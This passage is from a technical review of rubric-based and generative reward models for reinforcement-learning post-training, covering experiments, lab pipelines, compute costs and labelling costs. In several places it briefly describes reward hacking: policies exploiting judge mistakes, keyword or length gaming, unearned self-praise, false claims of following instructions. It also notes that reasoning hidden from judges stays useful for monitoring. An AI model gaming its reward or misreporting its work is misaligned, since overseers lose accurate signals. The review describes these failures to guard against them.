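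A correct criterion can still be useless for training. If every rollout for the acidosis question recommends a safe dose, the most important criterion in the rubric scores them all the same, so GRPO cannot use it to compare them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* therefore instructs its rubric writer to produce criteria that separate answers even when all of them are broadly acceptable. It also warns against criteria that a policy could satisfy with keywords, templates or length alone. *MatrixReward* (2026) has its rubric writer read four existing answers to the prompt before writing three to five criteria, which may help it see where answers differ.

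Developers can also train the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model writes several rubrics for one question. A judge uses each rubric to score two reports, one of which people preferred, and the model receives a reward for that rubric if the preferred report gets the higher total. The model also receives rewards for correct formatting and for a judge's rating of the rubric itself. The method resembles the reinforcement learning of judges described earlier, except that preference labels train the model that writes the criteria instead of the model that applies them.

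### Training policies on rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues ran what is still the most detailed experiment. They used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In all five versions below, the judge gave each rollout a single score from 1 to 10, but the information it received varied. The final scores are for 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

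| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by clinicians | 34.8 |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubrics added 12.0 points to the policy's score, but a reference answer alone added 7.8. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge specific information about the question, whether as a rubric or a reference answer. The weakest rubrics added only 0.3 points more than a reference answer, though the paper describes even these as significantly better.

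In another experiment with nearly the same set-up, rubrics written by a model from reference answers led to a score of 37.2 instead of 35.9, so small gaps in the table are hard to interpret. The 1.1-point advantage of model-written rubrics over the clinicians' could be chance. The result still suggests that a model with a good reference answer can write rubrics about as useful as an expert's, at least for this test.

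The weights mattered little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Covering many criteria seems more useful than weighting them carefully, although the judges in these tests decided for themselves how to combine the criteria. The study's other method, a sum with fixed weights, did worse overall than asking the judge for one score.

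Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, the policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them, so the weakest result with a rubric nearly matched the best without one. A rubric may therefore let a developer use a smaller judge, which saves compute when the judge has to read every rollout.

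HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also grades answers by rubrics. The best rubric method also beat direct scoring on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, by about 7% in relative terms. None of the rival methods used a trained scalar reward model, so the experiment shows that rubrics help a prompted judge, but not whether a scalar model trained on medical preferences would have done as well.

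Research in 2026 has concentrated on writing better rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rubrics from several sources. The reward rose by about 150 to 160% during training with the paper's own method, RRD, and by 10 to 20% with simpler rubrics. These percentages are a poor measure of quality because each policy's reward comes from its own rubric. The reward might rise from 0.3 to 0.75 under a strict rubric, a gain of 150%, but from 0.8 to 0.92 under an easy one, a gain of 15%. Better evidence comes from BiGGen Bench, a separate test of varied writing and reasoning tasks, on which the policies trained with RRD had the highest overall scores, 82.8% for Qwen3 and 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

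*Rubricon* (2026) compares its rubrics with RRD's in a cleaner design that changes only the rubrics. It trains the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and grades its answers to 500 other prompts by the experts' criteria. But the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scores both the training rollouts and the test answers. *MatrixReward* also uses a single judge for both, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as did Gunjal and colleagues with GPT-4o mini. A policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in training would therefore also score higher in the test. Grading by people or an unrelated judge would be more convincing. A later section covers experiments that check for this kind of reward hacking.

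Rubrics can also supplement a programmed check instead of replacing it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes mathematics rubrics that penalize unsound steps even when the final answer is right. An ordinary answer check would accept those solutions.

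### Judges that read a safety policy

Written criteria suit safety training because a laboratory usually has a policy on what its models should refuse. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, break such a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or is judgmental towards the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. A small linear model then turns these probabilities into a reward, which OpenAI adds to the score from a helpfulness reward model.

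The right answer depends on the kind of request. A request for help with a serious crime calls for a brief refusal without a lecture, while a message about self-harm calls for sympathy and a suggestion to seek help. A harmless question that sounds dangerous calls for a full answer. An apology can be desirable for one kind of request and a fault for another, so the weights differ between them. If OpenAI changes its policy on refusals, it can adjust the statements and weights without asking people to label thousands of new comparisons.

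With rule-based rewards, only the judge works from the rules. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches them to the policy as well:

1. A model receives a prompt along with the relevant safety rules, reasons about how the rules apply, and answers.
2. A judge that also has the rules discards poor examples.
3. The policy trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, without the rules in the prompt, so it has to learn them.
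4. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the policy's answers.

The judge is given the model's reasoning when it filters examples, but OpenAI withholds the reasoning from it during reinforcement learning. Rewarding the reasoning directly could train the policy to write reasoning that the judge scores highly but that doesn't reflect how the policy reaches its answers. OpenAI therefore gives the judge less information so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

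### Generative judges in published training pipelines

Several laboratories now report using generative reward models to train their main models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gives one of the fullest accounts in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). It trained Kimi K2 with programmed rewards for mathematics, logic and code, and had the model judge its own answers for creative writing and open-ended questions.

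Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on preference data so that it could judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs using three sets of criteria. The core set covered clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. The second set, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbade opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. K2 could weigh most criteria against its own judgment of what makes a good answer.

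The judge kept training on rollouts from tasks with programmed rewards. Moonshot reasons that a judge that gets better at recognizing correct solutions will also get better at judging subjective work. The idea is plausible, but the account of the method reports no experiment that tests it.

Other judges were used for narrower tasks. For complex instructions, a program checked requirements such as length, a language model checked those that needed interpretation, and a further check tested for false claims of having followed the instructions. Another judge checked each sentence of an answer for factual claims that the given text did not support. In the safety work, one model wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers and a judge used a rubric to decide whether each attempt had succeeded.

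The K2 report acknowledges that its criteria may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. The defect is in the criteria, so a more accurate judge would enforce the flawed criteria more effectively. Because Moonshot published them, outsiders can see where the tendency comes from, which would be much harder with a scalar model trained on private labels.

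Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot described in early 2026, uses generative judges more widely. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), they provide the reward for general tasks and supplement verified rewards for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. For example, a program can check whether code passes its tests, while the judge assesses whether the result looks good and has the right amount of detail. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make the reward harder to exploit. Other parts of the reward encourage short answers and score visual tasks with formulas. *Kimi K3* (2026) succeeded K2.5 in July.

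DeepSeek has gone further and dropped scalar reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes programmed checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model guided by rubrics for the rest. As with Kimi K2, the policy judges its own answers. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge, so better reasoning can improve both. But if the model has learned something false, it may include it in an answer and then approve that answer as the judge.

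In DeepSeek's pipeline, these rewards train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. The final model then learns from more than ten specialists by matching their word probabilities on text it writes itself. This distillation replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage. The judge therefore influences the final model only through the specialists and doesn't have to score rollouts during distillation.

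DeepSeek says the method improved performance with only a small number of human annotations. But it doesn't report an ablation (a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the generative judge) or how much compute the judge used. Moonshot's accounts of the rewards for K2 and K2.5 also omit both. The reports are good evidence that these laboratories consider generative judges worth using, but they don't show how much of a model's quality comes from the judge or whether a scalar model would have achieved more for the same compute.

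Other laboratories combine the methods differently. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, with verifiable rewards and then with a generative judge that reasons about two answers at a time. The judge compares each rollout only with the next one in a circle, so 16 rollouts need 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. For Qwen3, released earlier in 2025, Alibaba scored some general tasks with programmed rules and others with an existing Qwen model that was given a reference answer. Where no reference answer existed, Alibaba still relied on a scalar model trained on human preferences.

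Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The January 2026 version explains why the company wants certain behaviour, whereas the 2022 principles were mostly short instructions. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what kind of reward model, if any, learns from those rankings, and it gives no ablation or cost.

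## The computing cost of written judgements

Moonshot and DeepSeek don't publish how much compute their judges use, but a rough estimate requires only the judge's size and the numbers of tokens it reads and writes.

### The arithmetic of one judgement

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on guiding a model's search for solutions, applies this standard estimate to a whole generation. For a judge with N parameters, it gives

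operations = 2 × N × (tokens read + tokens written)

The estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. It also omits attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but for a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 2,500 tokens, it adds less than a tenth to the estimate.

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,500 = 24 trillion operations to read a prompt and answer of 1,500 tokens. A judge of the same size that reads the same text and writes 982 tokens, the average length of reasoning in an experiment described below, takes 40 trillion operations, or about 1.7 times as many. The difference is fairly small because both models have to read the prompt and answer, and writing a token takes the same number of operations as reading one.

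Voting adds much more computation. With 32 votes, the judge processes 1,500 + 32 × 982 = 32,924 tokens, about 22 times as many as the scalar model, if it reads the answer once and reuses the stored intermediate results for every vote. If it read the answer again for each vote, it would process about 53 times as many.

A pairwise judge reads two answers at a time, so if the request and instructions take up 500 of the 1,500 tokens, it reads 2,500 tokens per comparison. The table gives the compute needed to score a group of 8 rollouts with a model of 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the size of the scalar model that could score the same rollouts with the same compute.

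| Method | Tokens processed | Relative cost | Scalar model of equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 12,000 | 1 | 8 billion |
| One written judgement per rollout | 19,856 | 1.7 | 13 billion |
| 8 votes per rollout | 74,848 | 6.2 | 50 billion |
| All 28 pairs, one judgement each | 97,496 | 8.1 | 65 billion |
| 32 votes per rollout | 263,392 | 22 | 176 billion |

A fair test would therefore compare an 8-billion-parameter judge that uses 32 votes with a scalar model about as large as GPT-3. Most published comparisons instead use a scalar model the same size as the judge.

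The ratios also depend on the length of the judge's input. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average inputs ranging from 599 tokens on RewardBench to 1,660 on JudgeBench. With a 600-token input, the same 982-token judgement would take 2.6 times as much computation as a scalar score.

### Why the delay is larger

A scalar model needs only one pass, while a judge needs another for every token it writes. Besta and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's work (its total number of operations) from its depth (the longest chain of operations that must run in order). Writing the judgement adds about two thirds to the work but multiplies the depth, counted in passes, by almost a thousand.

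Each of these passes also takes a long time for how little arithmetic it does. To write one token, a GPU (the type of processor that runs these models) has to fetch all the model's weights from its memory. At two bytes per parameter, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100 can fetch about 2 terabytes per second, so each token takes about 8 milliseconds and the whole judgement about 8 seconds. Reading the answer requires fetching the weights only once, and its 24 trillion operations take about 0.08 seconds at the A100's top speed. The judgement therefore takes about 100 times as long as the scalar score, though it needs only 1.7 times the arithmetic.

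Measured gaps are even larger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one. Jiao and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model and 9.5 seconds for their own 8-billion-parameter two-turn judge.

These delays are for judgements written one at a time. A server can write many judgements at once, sharing each fetch of the weights among them, so each judgement still takes seconds but uses only a fraction of the GPU's time. As more are written together, the relative GPU time per judgement approaches the arithmetic ratio, until the stored results of unfinished judgements fill the GPU's memory.

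This helps explain why published ratios vary so widely. Liu, Xu and colleagues collected comparisons of generative models with scalar ones, with ratios from about 5 to 1,100. The lowest is a ratio of running times, 92.5 seconds against 18.7 for a thousand samples. The highest is a ratio of tokens written, about 1,100 by RM-R1 and one by a model that gives its verdict immediately. If these two models were the same size and each read 1,500 tokens, RM-R1 would do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic.

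Chen et al. and Jiao et al. both suggest having the policy generate its next batch of rollouts while the judge evaluates the current one. This hides much of the delay, but the judge still occupies its GPUs, and the policy learns from rollouts generated by a slightly older version of itself.

### The judge's share of a training run

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale report their hardware use in unusual detail. They used GRPO to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their main reasoning judges had 4 or 8 billion. The policy ran on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and the judge ran on another four. A run of 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours (32 × 120), half the total.

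Dividing this by the number of judgements gives the cost of one. The number of judgements is the number of training steps, times the prompts per step, times the rollouts per prompt. The team used a batch size of 1,024 and 8 rollouts per prompt, but a batch size can count either prompts or rollouts:

| What the 1,024 counts | Judgements in the run | GPU-seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 9.8 million | 1.4 |
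| Rollouts | 1.2 million | 11 |

The lower figure for GPU time is more plausible because the team's training software, verl, normally counts prompts. At 11 GPU-seconds, each GPU would also have generated only about 87 tokens per second, slower than the estimate above for a GPU judging one answer at a time.

Even 1.4 seconds is about 11 times what the arithmetic would take at the A100's top speed. Generating tokens uses the hardware inefficiently, and the judge's GPUs may also sit idle while the policy updates its weights. A developer who budgets by counting operations alone would therefore buy far too few GPUs.

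The team also had to train the judge. Fine-tuning took two or three passes over the data, at about 80 GPU-hours each, and reinforcement learning took another 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. The total, roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, excludes the compute a larger model used to label the training data. A judge that doesn't reason needed only one or two passes of fine-tuning, or at most about 160 GPU-hours. A laboratory can train a judge once and use it for many policies, but it has to run the judge anew for each one. Here, running the judge for a single policy took more than twice as many GPU-hours as training the judge.

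Pairwise judging took so much computing time that the team did not attempt larger experiments with it. Training a policy took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, which is unsurprising because a group of eight rollouts needs many comparisons. With the pairwise judge, 1,200 steps would take about a month.

Other training methods require even more calls to the judge. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* trains a small model to suggest ideas that help a larger one solve problems. To score eight suggestions for one problem, the larger model writes 1,024 answers and a judge checks each one before the small model's weights change.

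### What longer reasoning buys

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges to reason at different lengths. They used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and treated its scores as the truth. This model can reason with low, medium or high effort, and the team trained a separate version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on its reasoning at each level. They measured how well each version's scores agreed with the gold standard using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column applies the compute estimate, assuming the judge reads 1,500 tokens.

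| Effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement | Arithmetic relative to a scalar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 1.03 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 1.13 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 1.65 |

Returns diminish quickly. The first 157 extra tokens added 6.1 points and the next 781 added 3.4, so each token in the second group added about a ninth as much on average. The first gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the low-effort judge trained on 125,000 examples while the other two trained on about 165,000.

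The same experiment also allows a comparison between two judges that use nearly equal amounts of computation. A fine-tuned judge with 14 billion parameters that wrote only a score reached an agreement of 87.8. It needs 42 trillion operations to read 1,500 tokens, compared with 40 trillion for the smaller judge that reasons at length. The smaller judge's agreement was 1.5 points higher, but it took far longer. This is a small advantage on a test of 738 examples. The smaller judge had also learned from the gold standard's reasoning, while the larger judge had learned only from its scores.

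Using rubrics achieved the same agreement with less compute. When the gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, the 14-billion-parameter judge reached 89.7 without any reasoning of its own. Each rubric can be reused for all eight rollouts of a prompt and in any later run with the same prompt, so writing it adds little compute per judgement.

Long reasoning is hard to justify on agreement alone, but the policies trained with these judges differed far more than the agreement scores would suggest, as a later section describes.

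### Checking solutions or writing more of them

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of judging under a fixed compute budget. It compares using a model's compute to check its solutions to mathematics problems with using it to write more solutions. The alternative to checking is majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and gives the most common final answer, so no compute goes to a reward model.

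Their cost formula counts in units of one written solution. With S solutions, V written checks of each, and checks that are λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

C = S × (1 + λV)

In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote the solutions, and a fine-tuned version of it wrote the checks. A check could be up to twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. Four solutions with 32 checks each therefore took 4 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 260 units of compute, the same amount as majority voting with 260 solutions.

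Earlier studies had compared the two methods at the same number of solutions. By that measure checking looked efficient here too, since it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the cost of the checks, it needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting. It eventually did 3.8% better than the best result from voting, but with 128 times the compute. The pattern held for other models and tests:

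| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |

MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition. The MATH results come from a sample of 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is about five problems at most.

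Checking helped most on hard problems. Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and when the most common answer is wrong, more votes don't correct it. On the hardest level of MATH, checking raised the success rate by up to 30% in relative terms. A fine-tuned checker needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted one needed to reach the same success rate. QwQ-32B, the one model in the study trained to reason at length, needed the least extra compute to improve on voting, so checking may have become more worthwhile compared with voting as models have become better at it.

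Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

Majority voting works only if software can tell that two answers are the same. Software can count how many solutions end in 42, but it can't tally votes for poems, because no two will match. For open-ended requests, the realistic alternative that uses less compute than a written judgement is a scalar model.

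Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested that rival in mathematics as a reply to the earlier study. They trained a scalar model with only 1.5 billion parameters to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and combined its scores with majority voting. One way of combining them is to add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. Suppose six solutions give these results:

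| Final answer | Scores of its solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 35 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting picks 12 and best-of-N picks 35, but 20 has the highest total. An answer therefore needs both high scores and some support from other solutions, which protects against a single wrong solution that happens to score highly.

A model with 32 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Best-of-N, which picks the solution the scalar model scores highest, got 60.8% of the problems right, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Adding up the scores for each answer and picking the highest total got 68.8%, and a variant that penalizes answers with little support got 69.1%. The scalar model added only 2% to the arithmetic needed to write the solutions, and 1.7 seconds to a job that took almost 24 minutes on one GPU.

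The scalar model was compared with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters. Checking every solution once with Heimdall took 1.5 times as much computation as writing the solutions, and 76 times as much as the scalar model used. With a total computing budget large enough to write about 8 solutions, the scalar method was 6.1 points more accurate than Heimdall, and at twice that budget it was 2.5 points more accurate. Heimdall did better only at budgets above what it took to write about 35 solutions, when it checked each solution twice.

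Much of the 76-fold gap comes from size, because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters. The written checks account for the remaining factor of roughly 3.6. The study is good evidence that a small scalar model is a good use of compute when answers can be counted, but it can't show which kind of verifier is better at equal size. Liu, Xu and colleagues list nine comparisons with the same base model, and the generative model selected solutions better in all nine. However, those comparisons fix the number of solutions instead of the compute, which is the flaw Singhi and colleagues identified.

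### Reasoning only when unsure

If most pairs are easy, a judge can save compute by reasoning only about the difficult ones. Another approach is to write out less of the reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces most of the written text with internal states, which makes judging six to seven times faster.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a single model to judge either immediately or after reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on 20,000 preference pairs to give its verdict, A or B, as the first token. They then used GRPO to train it to reason whenever the prompt ends with the word "tie". In use, the model always starts with a fast verdict, and software adds "tie" if the model seems unsure.

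Whether the model reasons or keeps its fast verdict depends on two measurements. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the second reflects how much probability the model gives to tokens that aren't verdicts. The model reasons only if both indicate less confidence than it typically had when it judged training pairs correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the threshold for the gap was 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 leave a gap of 0.8, so the fast verdict stands. With 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.4, and the model reasons if the second measurement also indicates low confidence.

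The table gives average accuracy across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench for the 8-billion-parameter version, and the tokens saved compared with reasoning about every pair.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verdicts only | 77.6 | nearly all |
| Always reasoning | 84.2 | 0 |
| Reasoning if both measurements are low | 84.3 | 22.5% |
| Reasoning if the gap alone is small | 84.1 | 41% |

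The hybrid method kept the accuracy of full reasoning with 22.5% fewer tokens, and cut the average time per case from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. The paper presents the double test as the best compromise, but many developers would prefer to check only the gap, which saved almost twice as many tokens while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points.

Either way, the saving is relative to a judge that always reasons. The hybrid still reasoned through 61% of the pairs, and its 19.1 seconds is about 160 times as long as a fast verdict takes. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same base model, writes nothing and averaged 83.2%, only 1.1 points below the hybrid. It needed far more preference data, about 20 million annotations by the paper's count, so written reasoning here mainly used more compute in place of labels.

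The savings also shrink when judging is hard. The hybrid saved 39% of tokens on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench. A policy's rollouts for one prompt often resemble each other, so judging them during training may be closer in difficulty to JudgeBench.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A scalar model that uses little compute can pass its uncertain cases to a separate, more capable judge. If the scalar model uses 1 unit of compute per case, the judge uses J units and a fraction f of cases goes to the judge, the average is 1 + fJ units per case. With J = 22, as for 32 votes in the first table, sending 10% of cases to the judge uses 3.2 units per case, instead of 22 for the judge alone. The scheme works only if the router selects the cases in which the judge would do better.

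In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong judge. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 78.9% of the time. A leading scalar model with 8 billion parameters did so 46.6% of the time, which is below chance.

Their router distinguishes between two sources of uncertainty. A pair may be a close call on which people would disagree, in which case a stronger judge can't help much. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the scalar model's training data, in which case a judge with broader knowledge can help. The router therefore measures how far the scalar model's internal representation of a pair lies from those of its training pairs, which takes a single pass through the model. If the distance is above a threshold, the router sends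 the pair to DeepSeek-R1.

The scalar model in this system estimates the difference between two answers' rewards. A rollout's advantage is its average difference from the other rollouts in its group, and each difference can come from either the scalar model or DeepSeek-R1. If the scalar model puts rollout A ahead of B by 1.0 and ahead of C by 0.4, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks A above D, the first two differences are 1.0 and 0.4. The third is a fixed value, say 2, so A's advantage is (1.0 + 0.4 + 2) / 3 = 1.13.

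With the same number of calls to DeepSeek-R1, this router gave higher accuracy and better policies than sending random pairs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that the system's best version still reached only 65.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The remaining errors probably include many pairs on which the scalar model was confidently wrong, which a router based on that model's uncertainty cannot detect.

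The benefit of routing depends heavily on the signal used to choose which prompts to send to a better evaluator. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested routers that could send a quarter of 500 prompts. Sending the prompts on which the judge's top scores were closest captured only 5% of the gain from perfect routing. Close scores may reflect the prompt's difficulty rather than the chance that the judge is wrong. Asking the judge to state a range for each score, and sending the prompts with the widest ranges, captured 26%. Sampling several judgements and measuring their disagreement worked about as well, but the extra judgements use some of the compute that routing is meant to save. A developer should therefore compare any router with random selection, using the same total compute, before relying on it.

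## How much human labour is saved

Written judgements may be worth their computing cost if they replace human work. Papers on generative reward models often list less labelling among the benefits, but this can mean four different things:

- A reward model that uses critiques needs fewer human preference pairs to reach the same accuracy.
- A language model decides which answer is better, so no human labeller has to.
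- A language model writes the critiques that a judge learns from.
- A few written criteria do the work of many labels.

A developer can get any one of these savings without the others. Constitutional AI, for example, used AI judgements of harm but still trained a scalar reward model.

### How many labels a critique is worth

The best-known estimate, by Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, is that one good critique is worth about 40 plain preference pairs. They started with 5,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with one person's choice of the better answer. A language model wrote a short critique of every answer without seeing the choice, and a scalar model learned to score each answer together with its critique.

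The team then trained scalar models on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs without critiques. They used the resulting curve to find how many of these pairs a scalar model needed to match the RewardBench accuracy of a model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

| Model that wrote the critiques | Plain pairs needed to match | Plain pairs per critiqued pair |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B | about 62,000 | 12 |
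| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The figure of 40 is 200,000 divided by 5,000. It is a lower bound for GPT-4 Turbo's critiques but far above the results for the other critics. The figure is also per pair, and each pair comes with two critiques, so a single critique is worth half as much.

The advantage shrinks with more data. At 200,000 pairs, the models with and without Command R+'s critiques were about equally accurate, so a critiqued pair was worth roughly one plain pair instead of 18. Critiques helped on RewardBench's adversarial chat questions at every data size. Ye and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo's critiques only with 5,000 pairs, so the experiment can't show whether their larger advantage lasts with more data.

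The estimate also depends on starting from a weak model. The reward models in the scaling experiment were trained from a 35-billion-parameter base model. After training on 5,000 pairs without critiques, this model picked the better answer to ordinary chat requests only 25% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this to 38%, still worse than guessing. The team also tried Command R, a version of the model already trained on a large amount of preference data. With Command R, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories from 69.5% to 70.4%, and critiques from each of the other five models lowered it. A developer today would normally start from a model more like Command R.

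Using critiques in this way saves the developer 85,000 labels once, but in every training run the critic model must generate a critique of each answer that the reward model scores. Suppose a prompt and answer total 1,500 tokens and Command R+, which has 103 billion parameters, writes a 100-token critique. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter and token, scoring the answer then takes about 4.2 times as much arithmetic as it would without the critique.

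Later comparisons give mixed evidence on data efficiency. When Song and colleagues trained different reward models on the same 21,000 pairs, their judge beat a scalar model by 5.5 points, so writing out a judgement seems to get more out of a small dataset. But in results reported by Wang, Wang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained on about 80,000 pairs averaged 68.7% on seven benchmarks, while their own 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% after training on about twice as many pairs. The judge's base model scored only 52.1% before training, which probably explains much of the gap.

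The number of pairs is also a poor measure of human effort, because pairs vary widely in quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data did not improve a scalar model. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 carefully selected pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

### What labels cost

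*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, estimates that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's annotation rate at the time, $0.11 per 50 words, for 304 words of text. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts or setting up the AI labelling.

More recent prices for human labels are similar. Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In early 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues listed prices per million tokens of $2 for GPT-5 mini and $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a judge reads 2,500 tokens and writes 1,000, a verdict costs at most about $0.007 with GPT-5 mini and $0.05 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human label therefore costs roughly 2 to 100 times as much as an AI label. The ratio falls if the developer takes a vote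 over several AI judgements.

These prices are for quick choices by ordinary annotators. Paying $0.70 for five minutes is $8.40 an hour, too little to hire a doctor or an experienced programmer. When only a specialist can tell which answer is better, an AI label saves far more money, but its accuracy is harder to check.

### AI labels save work for scalar models too

AI labels save human labour even without a generative reward model, because a scalar model can learn from them just as well as from human labels. In an invented example, a scalar model needs 100,000 labelled pairs and a generative model that writes critiques needs 50,000. Human labels cost $0.50 each and AI labels cost $0.05.

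| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Judge | $25,000 | $2,500 |

A developer who moves from a scalar model with human labels to a judge with AI labels saves $47,500. Switching to AI labels would save $45,000 of that even with the scalar model, and the judge saves the other $2,500. If the developer kept using human labels, switching to the judge would save $25,000. Greater data efficiency therefore saves the most where AI labels are not good enough and each human label is expensive.

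Skywork-Reward-V2 shows how much a scalar model can gain from large-scale AI labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and, in two stages, selected 26 million for training.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Annotators checked a small share, and several language models labelled others, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a scalar model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each mistake the model made, they searched for eight similar new pairs and labelled those. If the model was right but gave the better answer a probability of only 0.6, they searched for 8 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.2 pairs, rounded up to four. They repeated the whole process eight times.

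The second stage needed no human work. The team trained another scalar model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining data. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best scalar model from the first stage.

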